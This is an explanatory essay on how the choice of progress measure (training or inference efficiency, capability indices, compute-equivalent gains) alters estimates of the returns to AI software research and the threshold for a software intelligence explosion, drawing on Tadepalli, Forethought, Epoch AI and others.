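# How the choice of algorithmic progress metric changes estimated research returns

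## Research returns and the feedback parameter r

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves when developers use more computing power (compute) and when researchers find better software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data that get more performance from the same hardware. The returns to software research are the amount of software progress that a given increase in research effort produces. Economists measure these returns with the feedback parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. The value of r matters because AI systems now do part of this research. If they came to do all of it, and r were above one, software progress could speed itself up without new chips or researchers. Researchers call this possibility a software intelligence explosion.

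An estimate of r is usually the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, and it can change greatly depending on how efficiency is measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the growth of staff at the leading AI laboratories at 0.86 log points a year, a factor of about 2.4. (Log points express growth in natural logarithms, so doubling every year is 0.69 log points.) The slowest rate of software progress that Tadepalli collects is 0.09 log points a year, from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Dividing 0.09 by 0.86 gives an r of about 0.1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an informal analysis of language models, which found that the amount of text a dollar buys from models of equal performance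 has doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. That is a tenfold increase a year, or 2.31 log points, and dividing it by the same staff growth gives an r of about 2.7.

Progress by a workforce of AI researchers would soon slow down under the first figure and accelerate under the second, even though both calculations use the same research effort. Neither numerator is an exact measure of software progress, because the first leaves out every gain that grows with the size of the training run, and the second includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins along with better software.

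### The law of motion

The equation behind r comes from growth economics. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is research input (researchers' labour and, in some estimates, compute for experiments), and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A. The two exponents determine the returns to research.

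The exponent β represents how much harder ideas get to find. When β is positive, a research team of constant size produces slower proportional growth as its field advances. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves that growth rate. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicate text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

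The exponent λ measures how the pace of research changes when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the pace. When λ is below one, parallel teams partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Most of the growth literature finds λ below one, but estimates from AI data are not reliably below one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average the central estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken at face value, a λ of 1.40 means that additional researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. That may be true, but it is more likely that the data constrain λ only loosely.

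The feedback parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. It compares how much added effort speeds up progress with how much progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Only this ratio can be estimated from the data without further assumptions, because technology has no natural unit and changing the unit changes the result. For example, measuring progress by the square of A instead of A would double both the growth rate and r.

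### The growth-rate shortcut

Most estimates for AI skip the separate exponents. Suppose efficiency grows at a steady rate. Then the left-hand side of the law of motion is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, and the lift from growing input must exactly cancel the drag from harder ideas. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives λ × g_I = β × g_A, where g_I and g_A are the growth rates of input and of efficiency. Rearranged:

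r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

Suppose efficiency triples every year while research input doubles every year. The growth rates are 1.10 and 0.69 log points, and their ratio, r, is 1.58. Equivalently, each doubling of input accompanies a tripling of efficiency, which is 1.58 doublings. The definition of r uses cumulative input and the formula uses current input, but they give the same value here because cumulative and current input grow at the same rate under steady exponential growth.

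Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it for back-of-the-envelope work. It is exact when input and efficiency both grow exponentially, and a fair approximation when input rises throughout and λ is large, but it can mislead when λ is small. Another weakness is that the two growth rates often come from different years. Tadepalli's staff figure describes the period since late 2022. The 0.09 describes 2012 to 2023, and another rate in the same paper covers only April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that neither changed much between the periods.

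Better methods need more data. Erdil and colleagues need at least four data points to estimate λ, β and θ together with even a simple noise term, and few fields of software have a usable series. Computer chess is an exception because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, estimate the gain in playing strength from each improvement they adopt. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) describes how researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same strength, used the number of tests run on proposed changes as the research input, and estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical solver, the researchers had only a single average growth rate for output, which they used to update a loose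 prior over the parameters. This is more careful than a simple division, but it still depends on one measured rate of progress, so the choice of measure largely determines the estimate of r.

### Why one is the threshold

As long as people do the research, a more efficient AI system does not enlarge the research workforce. If the number of researchers in the law of motion is constant and β is positive, the growth rate falls with every advance, whatever the value of r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed. The paper notes that historical estimates for software do not meet this condition without an additional feedback loop.

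Automated research creates the feedback loop. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the systems come to need half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research input is proportional to efficiency: I = cA, where c is the compute. Substituting this into the law of motion makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than one. It stays constant if r equals one and falls if r is less than one.

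Forethought illustrates the mechanism with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them, and if the doubling after that takes eighteen, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes sooner still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time.

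For any r, with λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 35% longer at r = 0.7 and 18% shorter at r = 1.4. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

| Doubling of efficiency | Days at r = 0.7 | Days at r = 1 | Days at r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 25 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 20 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 17 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 14 |
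| All five | 300 | 152 | 106 |

In the table, progress at r = 0.7 slows over time but is still fast by ordinary standards, with efficiency rising 32-fold in ten months. If the column for r = 1.4 continued indefinitely, it would add up to less than six months, after which the equation yields infinite efficiency, which is impossible in reality. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence, that hardware can only run so fast, and that r must eventually fall below one as physical limits come near.

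Although r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, it does not determine how quickly this happens. The exponent in the growth equation is the difference λ − β, which can vary even when the ratio r stays the same. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, r is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With λ = 1 and nearly the same r, each doubling takes 82% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as theirs does, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months in the first case and about 22 in the second.

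This simple threshold leaves out the experiments that research also depends on. Epoch AI cautions that unless software progress makes those experiments much cheaper, the calculation overstates the case for an explosion. Tadepalli adds that AI systems must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep the people doing them from becoming the bottleneck. The threshold of one also fits some units of progress better than others, because an AI workforce grows directly when systems become cheaper to run, but not when they become cheaper to train.

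### What can stand in the numerator

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to build a model. Inference compute is the amount used to run the finished model, and experiment compute is the amount researchers use to test ideas. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different models. Loss is a more basic measure of how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text, which is the task it learns from. It is the average error of those predictions over a large sample, so a lower loss is better.

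A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates training compute, and often model and data size, to loss or another measure of performance. These curves can be very regular. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Researchers can also use a scaling law to express an improvement in quality as a multiple of compute. If a new method lowers the loss, the old method's curve shows how much more compute would have achieved the same reduction. Growth rates for A nearly always rely on this kind of conversion.

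The measures in use differ in what they hold fixed and what they count:

- Training efficiency is performance per unit of training compute, which researchers track through the fall in compute needed to reach a given loss or score. Tadepalli cites 0.99 log points a year for language models and 0.92 for image recognition.
- A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match an older one. The 0.09 comes from experiments of this type, after removal of the gains that depend on scale.
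- Inference efficiency is performance per unit of compute spent on running a model. Tadepalli's figure is 1.17, inferred from the prices of openly available models after an allowance for better hardware.
- Cost efficiency is the same idea in dollars, without that allowance, and it gives the 2.31 behind the r of 2.7.
- Sample efficiency counts the training data or practice that a system needs to reach a given score. On Atari video games it doubled every 10 to 18 months.
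- A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Its points are not multiples of compute, so they need converting before they can enter the ratio.

The denominator, growth in research input, is also open to dispute. Tadepalli's figure of 0.86 log points a year lies between the growth rates of staff at OpenAI (0.85) and at AI laboratories more widely (0.88). Adding experiment compute raises the figure to 1.15, which lowers every r by a quarter. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points, and using that figure would multiply every r by four. But when Tadepalli simulated the chance of an explosion over the plausible range of each input, knowing the growth of research input would have removed only 11% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing the rate of efficiency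 progress would have removed 45%, more than all the other inputs together. To isolate the effect of the progress measure, one must vary only the numerator and hold research input to one stated series, either staff (0.86 log points a year) or staff plus experiment compute (1.15).

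## Which measure of progress feeds back into research

Suppose two analysts study the same laboratory over the same years. The first measures its algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a stated level of performance. The second uses B, which equals A raised to the power η. They arrive at different values of r from the same discoveries.

The growth rate of B is η times the growth rate of A. Substituting A = B^(1/η) into the law of motion gives:

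(1/B) × dB/dt = η × θ × B^(−β/η) × I^λ

The exponent on research input is still λ, but the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find is now β/η instead of β. The ratio of the two is therefore η × λ/β, so r_B = η × r_A.

If η = 2 and each doubling of research input produces 0.7 doublings of A, the first analyst finds an r of 0.7. B quadruples every time A doubles, so the second analyst finds an r of 1.4. If both compare their result with a threshold of one, the first predicts that AI researchers' progress would slow down and the second that it would accelerate. These predictions are about the same laboratory, so they cannot both be right. The analysts' mistake is to use the same threshold for both measures. Researchers could easily make this mistake, because where a scaling law relates loss to a power of compute, the fall in loss and the fall in compute are related in the same way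 as A and B.

A change of unit does not affect r if B is A multiplied by a constant, as when one analyst sets efficiency in 2012 to 1 and another sets it to 100. The growth rate is the same in both units, and the constant changes only θ, the overall pace.

An index that is the logarithm of efficiency causes more trouble, because it doesn't give a constant r. The Epoch Capabilities Index is roughly of this kind, since its scores have risen by nearly equal steps each time training compute was multiplied by the same factor. Suppose an index gains 15 points every year while research staff grow by 0.86 log points. When the index is at 100, those 15 points are a gain of 0.14 log points, so r is 0.16. At 150, r is 0.11, and it keeps falling towards zero even though the research hasn't changed. Adding 1,000 points to every score would push r below 0.02. Taking the exponential of the index restores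 a constant r, but its value then depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. With e^(index), r is about 17, and with e^(index/10), it is about 1.7.

### What does not depend on the unit

The missing quantity is the amount of research that a gain in the measure produces. Economists express it as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input. Call the progress measure X and suppose that research input depends on it as I = c × X^ε, where ε is the elasticity. The simple feedback loop described earlier took ε to be one. Substituting the general form into the law of motion makes the growth rate of X proportional to X^(λε − β), which rises with X only if λε is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition:

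r × ε > 1

Changing the unit doesn't change this product. If B = A² and research labour doubles whenever A doubles, then it takes two doublings of B to double research labour, so switching from A to B halves ε and doubles r. The table applies this to the laboratory above, assuming that doubling A doubles automated research labour.

| Progress measure | r | Elasticity of research labour to the measure | Product | r needed for acceleration |
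|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1,000 × A | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| A² | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| √A | 0.35 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Progress slows in every row. The threshold for r is 1 if doubling the measure doubles automated research labour, and 1/ε otherwise.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* splits ε into two steps. Better algorithms do no research by themselves. They make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems then add to the research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires that

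(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

where both responses are elasticities. The derivation starts from the two ways in which existing efficiency affects the speed of new improvements, dA/dt. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and in the notation used here this direct effect has an elasticity of 1 − β. Efficiency also acts through the loop, with an elasticity equal to λ times the two responses. Growth accelerates if the two effects add up to more than one. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β, which must be positive, leaves λ/β times the two responses, and λ/β is the familiar r.

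The paper defines capability as the exponential of the Epoch index and puts the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5. If capability were defined as e^(index/10) instead, that response would be about 0.65, and the response of research effort to capability would be ten times larger. The paper notes that the product of the two responses would stay the same.

The response of research effort to capability is the hardest of the three factors to measure. The paper offers one way to estimate it from laboratories' budgets. If a laboratory divides its spending to get the most research for its money, the elasticity of total effort to any one input equals that input's share of spending. But laboratories publish almost nothing about what they spend on running AI systems for research.

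Under the budget argument, the threshold depends heavily on full automation. Suppose a laboratory spends a quarter of its research budget on running AI researchers, and their efficiency doubles. They do twice as much work, but total research effort rises by only about 19%, because the elasticity of research effort to AI labour is 0.25. Progress in inference efficiency would then need an r above four to sustain an acceleration. This threshold falls to one only when AI labour makes up all of the research effort, with no separate contribution from people or experiments.

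The condition also makes a strong simplification by combining human researchers, automated researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity of effort. This assumes that all of them face the same difficulty in finding new ideas, which is why data about human researchers can be used to draw conclusions about AI researchers. The condition concerns growth in efficiency, and capability could stagnate while efficiency accelerated, for instance if models were approaching a hard ceiling on what they can do. The paper's best guess is that capability has so far responded to efficiency at a roughly constant rate.

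### Training efficiency, inference efficiency and capability compared

Inference efficiency comes closest to meeting the standard. It drives the simple feedback loop. When a system needs less compute to run, more copies of it can run, and these add labour on any task the system can already do. Chan and colleagues use this loop as their simplest case, with research labour proportional to A. The copies may duplicate one another's work, but λ already accounts for that.

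Training efficiency affects research less directly. More efficient training adds no copies by itself, but a laboratory can use the compute it saves to train a more capable system, or it can finish training sooner. In Forethought's example, a laboratory splits a 30-fold gain between a training run three times shorter and a tenfold gain that goes into a larger system. The shorter run removes a delay but adds no researchers. The larger system may do better research, but it may also need more compute to run, so fewer copies would fit on the same chips. Chan and colleagues can still make research labour proportional to A in this case, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the capability gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

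One way to turn training gains into research labour is to train a small model for much longer than usual, or to train it to imitate a larger one (distillation), so that it reaches a given level of performance with less inference compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI that using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts inference compute about tenfold. At that rough rate, one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to between half a doubling and one doubling of research labour, and an r based on training efficiency would have to exceed a threshold between one and two. This assumes that the trade-off continues to hold as the models shrink, which it may not.

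Capability has no natural doubling, so Forethought counts a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the cognitive output of AI systems as much as doubling their efficiency would. This makes the threshold of one correct by construction, but applying the definition requires knowing how many copies of the old system one copy of the new system is worth. For some research there may be no such number. Tadepalli argues that a theory with a single stock of research labour implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about one genius and a very large number of mediocre researchers. If they are right, gains in capability can be worth far more than any plausible increase in the number of copies,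 and an r based on efficiency understates the feedback.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow capability that helps find better algorithms from the broad capabilities that produce economic value. Only the narrow capability feeds back into research. An index that averages over many subjects could therefore rise slowly while AI research accelerates, or rise quickly because of gains in subjects that don't contribute to AI research.

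### From training efficiency to research labour

Most of the available data concern training, so estimating r for an automated workforce requires converting them. Forethought's report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows how much judgement this takes. Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimates of r. For image recognition the median was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, and the central estimates for four other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the image recognition figure describes the efficiency of training systems, not of running them, and so is not straightforwardly a condition for an explosion.

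The report connects training efficiency to running efficiency by comparing growth rates for language models. Training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, which the report treats as too slow because it omits improvements made after the main training run. The amount of text per dollar had doubled about every four months, which it treats as too fast because software was not the only cause. The report takes the midpoint, six months, as the doubling time for both training and running efficiency. If both do grow at the same rate in response to the same research, an r estimated for one can be used for the other. But the six-month figure is a compromise between a training rate and a price rate, so it is weak evidence that the two efficiencies grow equally fast.

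The report also considers upward adjustments to r. Developers improve finished models with further training, better prompts and "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. These gains multiply the gains from better training algorithms, as do gains from methods that make a model produce text faster. When two gains multiply, their growth rates add, so a second source of progress that grows as fast as the first doubles r. The report therefore allows an increase of up to a factor of two. It then suggests that capability gains missing from the efficiency data could plausibly justify another factor of two.

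In terms of the unit-free condition, doubling r to account for missed capability gains amounts to assuming that research labour rises with the square of measured efficiency. The report argues for a large adjustment on the grounds that new capabilities have added much more to the usefulness of AI than lower costs have. For example, developers cared more about the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than about the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is good evidence that efficiency data leave out something important, but it does not establish a factor of two, because usefulness to customers is not the same as research labour.

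After these steps, the report's best guess for r is about 1 to 4. It lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 when hardware is fixed, mainly because researchers would have less compute for experiments. Applying both upward adjustments in full to the image recognition figure would give 5.6, so the final range does not come from simply multiplying the initial estimates by the adjustments. Together, the adjustments are large enough to move a central estimate of r from well below one to well above it.

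Davidson and Thomas Houlden returned to the question later in 2025, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* According to Tadepalli, they also rely on training efficiency. Their central value for r is 1.2, based on computer vision. Their range extends a factor of three in each direction, from 0.4 to 3.6, and covers both a rapid acceleration and a steep slowdown.

Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, object to this kind of conversion in the supplement to their paper. They write that inference efficiency corresponds most directly to the size of an automated workforce, but that it is unclear how to translate gains in training efficiency into a number of researchers. Existing estimates of r for AI research nevertheless use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the returns to inference research are similar. They add that a proper estimate would include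 both kinds of improvement and weigh them against each other, but no one has yet worked out how.

The objection applies to their own calculation too. Their average r of 1.39 leads to acceleration only if each doubling of the measured efficiency adds at least 0.72 doublings of research labour. Epoch AI's exchange rate ranges from half a doubling to one. Multiplying it by 1.39 gives between about 0.7 and 1.4, and acceleration requires at least 1. Including gains in inference efficiency that don't come from training, or capability gains worth more than extra copies, would raise the product, but no measurement yet shows by how much.

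### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli avoids converting one kind of progress into the other. In his model, AI research consists of a continuous range of tasks. A fixed staff of human researchers can do any of them, while AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips can do only some. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is the output a unit of inference compute yields on those tasks.

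Both quantities depend on an underlying level of technology, A, which follows the same law of motion as before. Efficiency rises with A with an elasticity of η. The share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks with an elasticity of μ. A third parameter, σ, measures how easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. At σ = 0 it cannot do so at all, and Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61. The model produces an explosion if, and only if, two returns are both greater than one:

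- efficiency returns, r_E = λη/β
- capability returns, r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The expression for r_E is the change-of-unit formula from the start of this section, with efficiency in place of B. The level of technology has no natural unit, and redefining it would change η, μ and β by the same proportion. Both returns would stay the same, so data can identify them even though the separate parameters remain unknown.

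Efficiency gains alone can raise research output only so far. If AI could do half of all research tasks at no cost, human researchers would still have to do the other half. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process comes to limit the whole. The laboratory's maximum research output is its human-only output multiplied by (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where α is the automated share of tasks. With σ at 0.61, that ceiling is about six times the human-only level when half the tasks are automated, and roughly 370 times when 90% are. Raising the ceiling further requires AI that is capable of doing more of the tasks.

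Capability without efficiency fails for a different reason. Suppose the chips can support AI labour equal to three times the human staff. As AI learns to do more tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more of them, and total research input can never exceed four times the human staff. Better efficiency increases the number of automated researchers. Without it, their number is fixed, and growth slows just as it does with a fixed human staff.

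In Tadepalli's model, the smaller of the two returns determines whether growth accelerates in the long run, so no amount of capability progress can make up for efficiency returns of 0.9. Forethought instead raises a single r to allow for capability gains. The models differ because Forethought starts from the moment when AI can already do every research task, whereas in Tadepalli's model some tasks always remain for humans.

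### What the two returns come to

Tadepalli pools four published efficiency growth rates into a baseline of 0.92 log points a year. Dividing this by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r_E of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep growth from slowing.

Measuring progress by capability takes more steps, because no one has a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli begins with the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. How much research work a longer horizon automates depends on how working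 hours are distributed across tasks of different lengths. He assumes a Pareto tail, a distribution in which the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls by the same proportion each time that length doubles. His fitted distribution implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He then converts the shrinking human share into growth in the ceiling on research output, using the exponent 1/(1 − σ).

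The intermediate figures show how strongly the unit affects the result, even within one calculation. The rates and ratios in the first three rows follow from Tadepalli's inputs.

| Measure of capability progress | Log points a year | Doublings per doubling of research input |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon, all causes | 1.93 | 2.24 |
| Growth of the time horizon from software | 0.89 | 1.03 |
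| Shrinkage of the human-only share of work | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Growth of the ceiling on research output | 2.97 | 3.45 |

Only the figure in the last row, 3.45, is r_C, because only the ceiling is measured in units of research output and so has a threshold of one. Dividing the growth of the time horizon by the growth of staff would give a number that looks like r but has a different threshold.

Tadepalli then draws every input at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E and 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C. The median r_C is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because some input ranges extend much further in the unfavourable direction than in the favourable one. Both returns exceed one in 49% of the draws, only r_C does in 37%, only r_E does in 7%, and neither does in 7%.

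He cautions that 49% is the share of draws from distributions he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. He considers the data too noisy, and too dependent on past rather than current AI development, to support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it gives the lower return in 80% of the draws. That comparison depends on the assumptions behind r_C, but not on the growth rate of research input, which appears in the denominator of both returns.

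The Pareto tail is one of the weaker assumptions. Tadepalli fits it to METR tasks that took people more than four hours, and only 15 of those have measured times. The longest took 18.5 hours, so the model extrapolates from tasks lasting a day or two to research projects lasting months. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, each doubling of the horizon automates an estimated 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and r_C falls to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that extra output on one task never makes up for a shortage on another, has nearly the same effect on r_C by itself. With both changes, r_C drops to about 0.5. The calculation also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, which is crude because models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

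The model does not include experiment compute. Tadepalli calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and describes the model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. If research needs experiments as well as labour, progress could slow down for lack of chips to test ideas on, even if both returns exceed one.

Other omissions could lead the model to understate the chance of an explosion. The model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because it would treat an AI system that chose research directions better than any human as only a more efficient worker on that task. It also rules out full automation, because the human-only share of work shrinks but never reaches zero. If AI did take over every task, the human bottleneck would disappear and the simpler threshold for inference efficiency would apply. In the simulation, r_E exceeds one in 56% of the draws, only slightly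 more often than both conditions hold together. Tadepalli warns, however, that a fully automated laboratory would need a different model.

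## Compute-equivalent gain and how it is estimated

Tadepalli's two values of r, like the earlier ones, are based on a rate of efficiency growth, and most available rates are for training efficiency. Researchers cannot observe training efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing an old method with a new one and estimating how much compute the new one saves. This saving is the compute-equivalent gain, and different ways of estimating it can give different results even for a single benchmark.

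### The definition

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact definition, which compares an old training method with a new one on a fixed measure of performance, such as loss. The compute-equivalent gain is the function f for which the new method performs as well with compute C/f(C) as the old method does with compute C. A training method here means everything except the amount of compute, including the model's architecture and how its developer divides compute between a larger model and more data.

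Each value of this function is a multiplier. Suppose the old method needs 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to reach a certain loss, and the new method needs 10^19. Then f(10^20) is 10, but f(10^24) is still unknown. Most published estimates report one multiplier and treat f as constant, although later experiments found gains that vary with compute.

The term itself is older than the function. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced it to compare improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, such as giving it a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. Researchers had tested these improvements on different benchmarks with different scoring, so the paper converted all of them into training compute:

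1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute and add the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The result is the same kind of ratio as f, but here C is the new method's budget, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's. This difference doesn't matter if f is constant. But if f(C) = (C/10^16)^0.25, where C is the old method's budget, the gain at 10^20 FLOP is 10 when the old method has that budget and about 22 when the new one does.

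Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could often derive only a lower bound from published results. For instance, Toolformer, which can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The gain depends heavily on the test. Training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the compute when measured on instruction-following, but it gave no gain on many standard language tests.

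The gain also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. On a mathematics benchmark, having a second model pick the best of 100 attempted solutions improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. A laboratory that used this technique for all its automated research could run far fewer automated researchers, even though its compute-equivalent gain had gone up.

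Effective compute is the amount of compute used in training multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, which is a ratio. A laboratory that uses 10^24 FLOP for a training run and has a gain of 10 over some older method has 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, in the older method's units. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, before the gain had its present name. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain and concluded that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. This assumes that a gain measured on small image classifiers also holds for the largest systems of 2018, and they describe the calculation as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

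### Holding the score fixed

The simplest way to estimate the gain is to choose a score that an old model reached and track the least compute that any later model needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into categories. Their reference model was AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Their version of it had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images.

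They trained a series of later designs until each matched AlexNet's score, and counted the operations per image, the images in each pass through the data, and the number of passes. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes, each with half the computation. Over about seven years, this means the compute requirement halved roughly every 16 months.

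This approach requires no theory of how performance depends on compute, but it yields f at only one point, AlexNet's own training budget. The result also depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 instead of 44, and the halving time would have lengthened to just under 18 months. The result also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Lowering it more smoothly over the course of training often raised the measured efficiency of later models by a factor of two to four, with little effect on their final accuracy.

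Hernandez and Brown thought their estimate of 44 was more likely too low than too high. Developers had tuned the later models for final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and the comparison left out savings from less precise arithmetic. It also started with AlexNet's result, so it excluded any compute savings from AlexNet itself.

The paper also has some evidence for whether training and inference efficiency grow together, as Forethought had to assume. The compute needed to run an image classifier at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months. This rate is very close to the training figure, but Hernandez and Brown had few measurements of inference, all from image recognition.

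### Fitting a curve to published models

A second approach uses every model for which researchers can find a score, a date and an estimate of the resources used in training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on standard collections of text. In simplified notation, they fitted this equation:

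L = a / (N^m × e^(pt)) + b / (D^n × e^(qt))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), D the amount of training text, and t the number of years since a reference date. The fit determines the values of the other letters. Without the two exponential terms, this is an ordinary scaling law. These terms let the loss fall with the publication date even when N and D stay the same.

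The time terms translate into compute in two steps. Multiplying N^m by e^(pt) has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(pt/m), so a model of fixed size behaves as if it grew by p/m log points a year. In the same way, a fixed amount of data behaves as if it grew by q/n. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up:

growth of efficiency = p/m + q/n

halving time of the compute requirement = ln 2 / (p/m + q/n)

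The answer was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had earlier done the same for ImageNet. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so their equation uses the S-shaped logistic function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Apart from a noise term, it is:

accuracy = S(u) × S(v)

u = u₀ + pt + m × ln(compute)

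v = v₀ + qt + n × ln(number of training images)

A year of progress raises u by p, the same effect as raising ln(compute) by p/m. The compute requirement therefore halves every (ln 2) × m/p years. The fitted values, 0.154 for m and 0.159 for p, give a halving time of about eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4. Their estimate of q, the improvement in the use of data, was too small to distinguish from zero.

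Both equations use a model's publication date in place of a description of its algorithm. They assume that all models published on the same day have the same algorithmic quality, that this quality improves at a constant exponential rate, and that it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The last assumption makes f constant by construction. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the exponents m and n changed over time, and these predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred one. The data therefore cannot show whether f was constant. The data also cannot show that progress was steady. Erdil and Besiroglu write that they assumed a constant rate because they had too few models to estimate anything more flexible.

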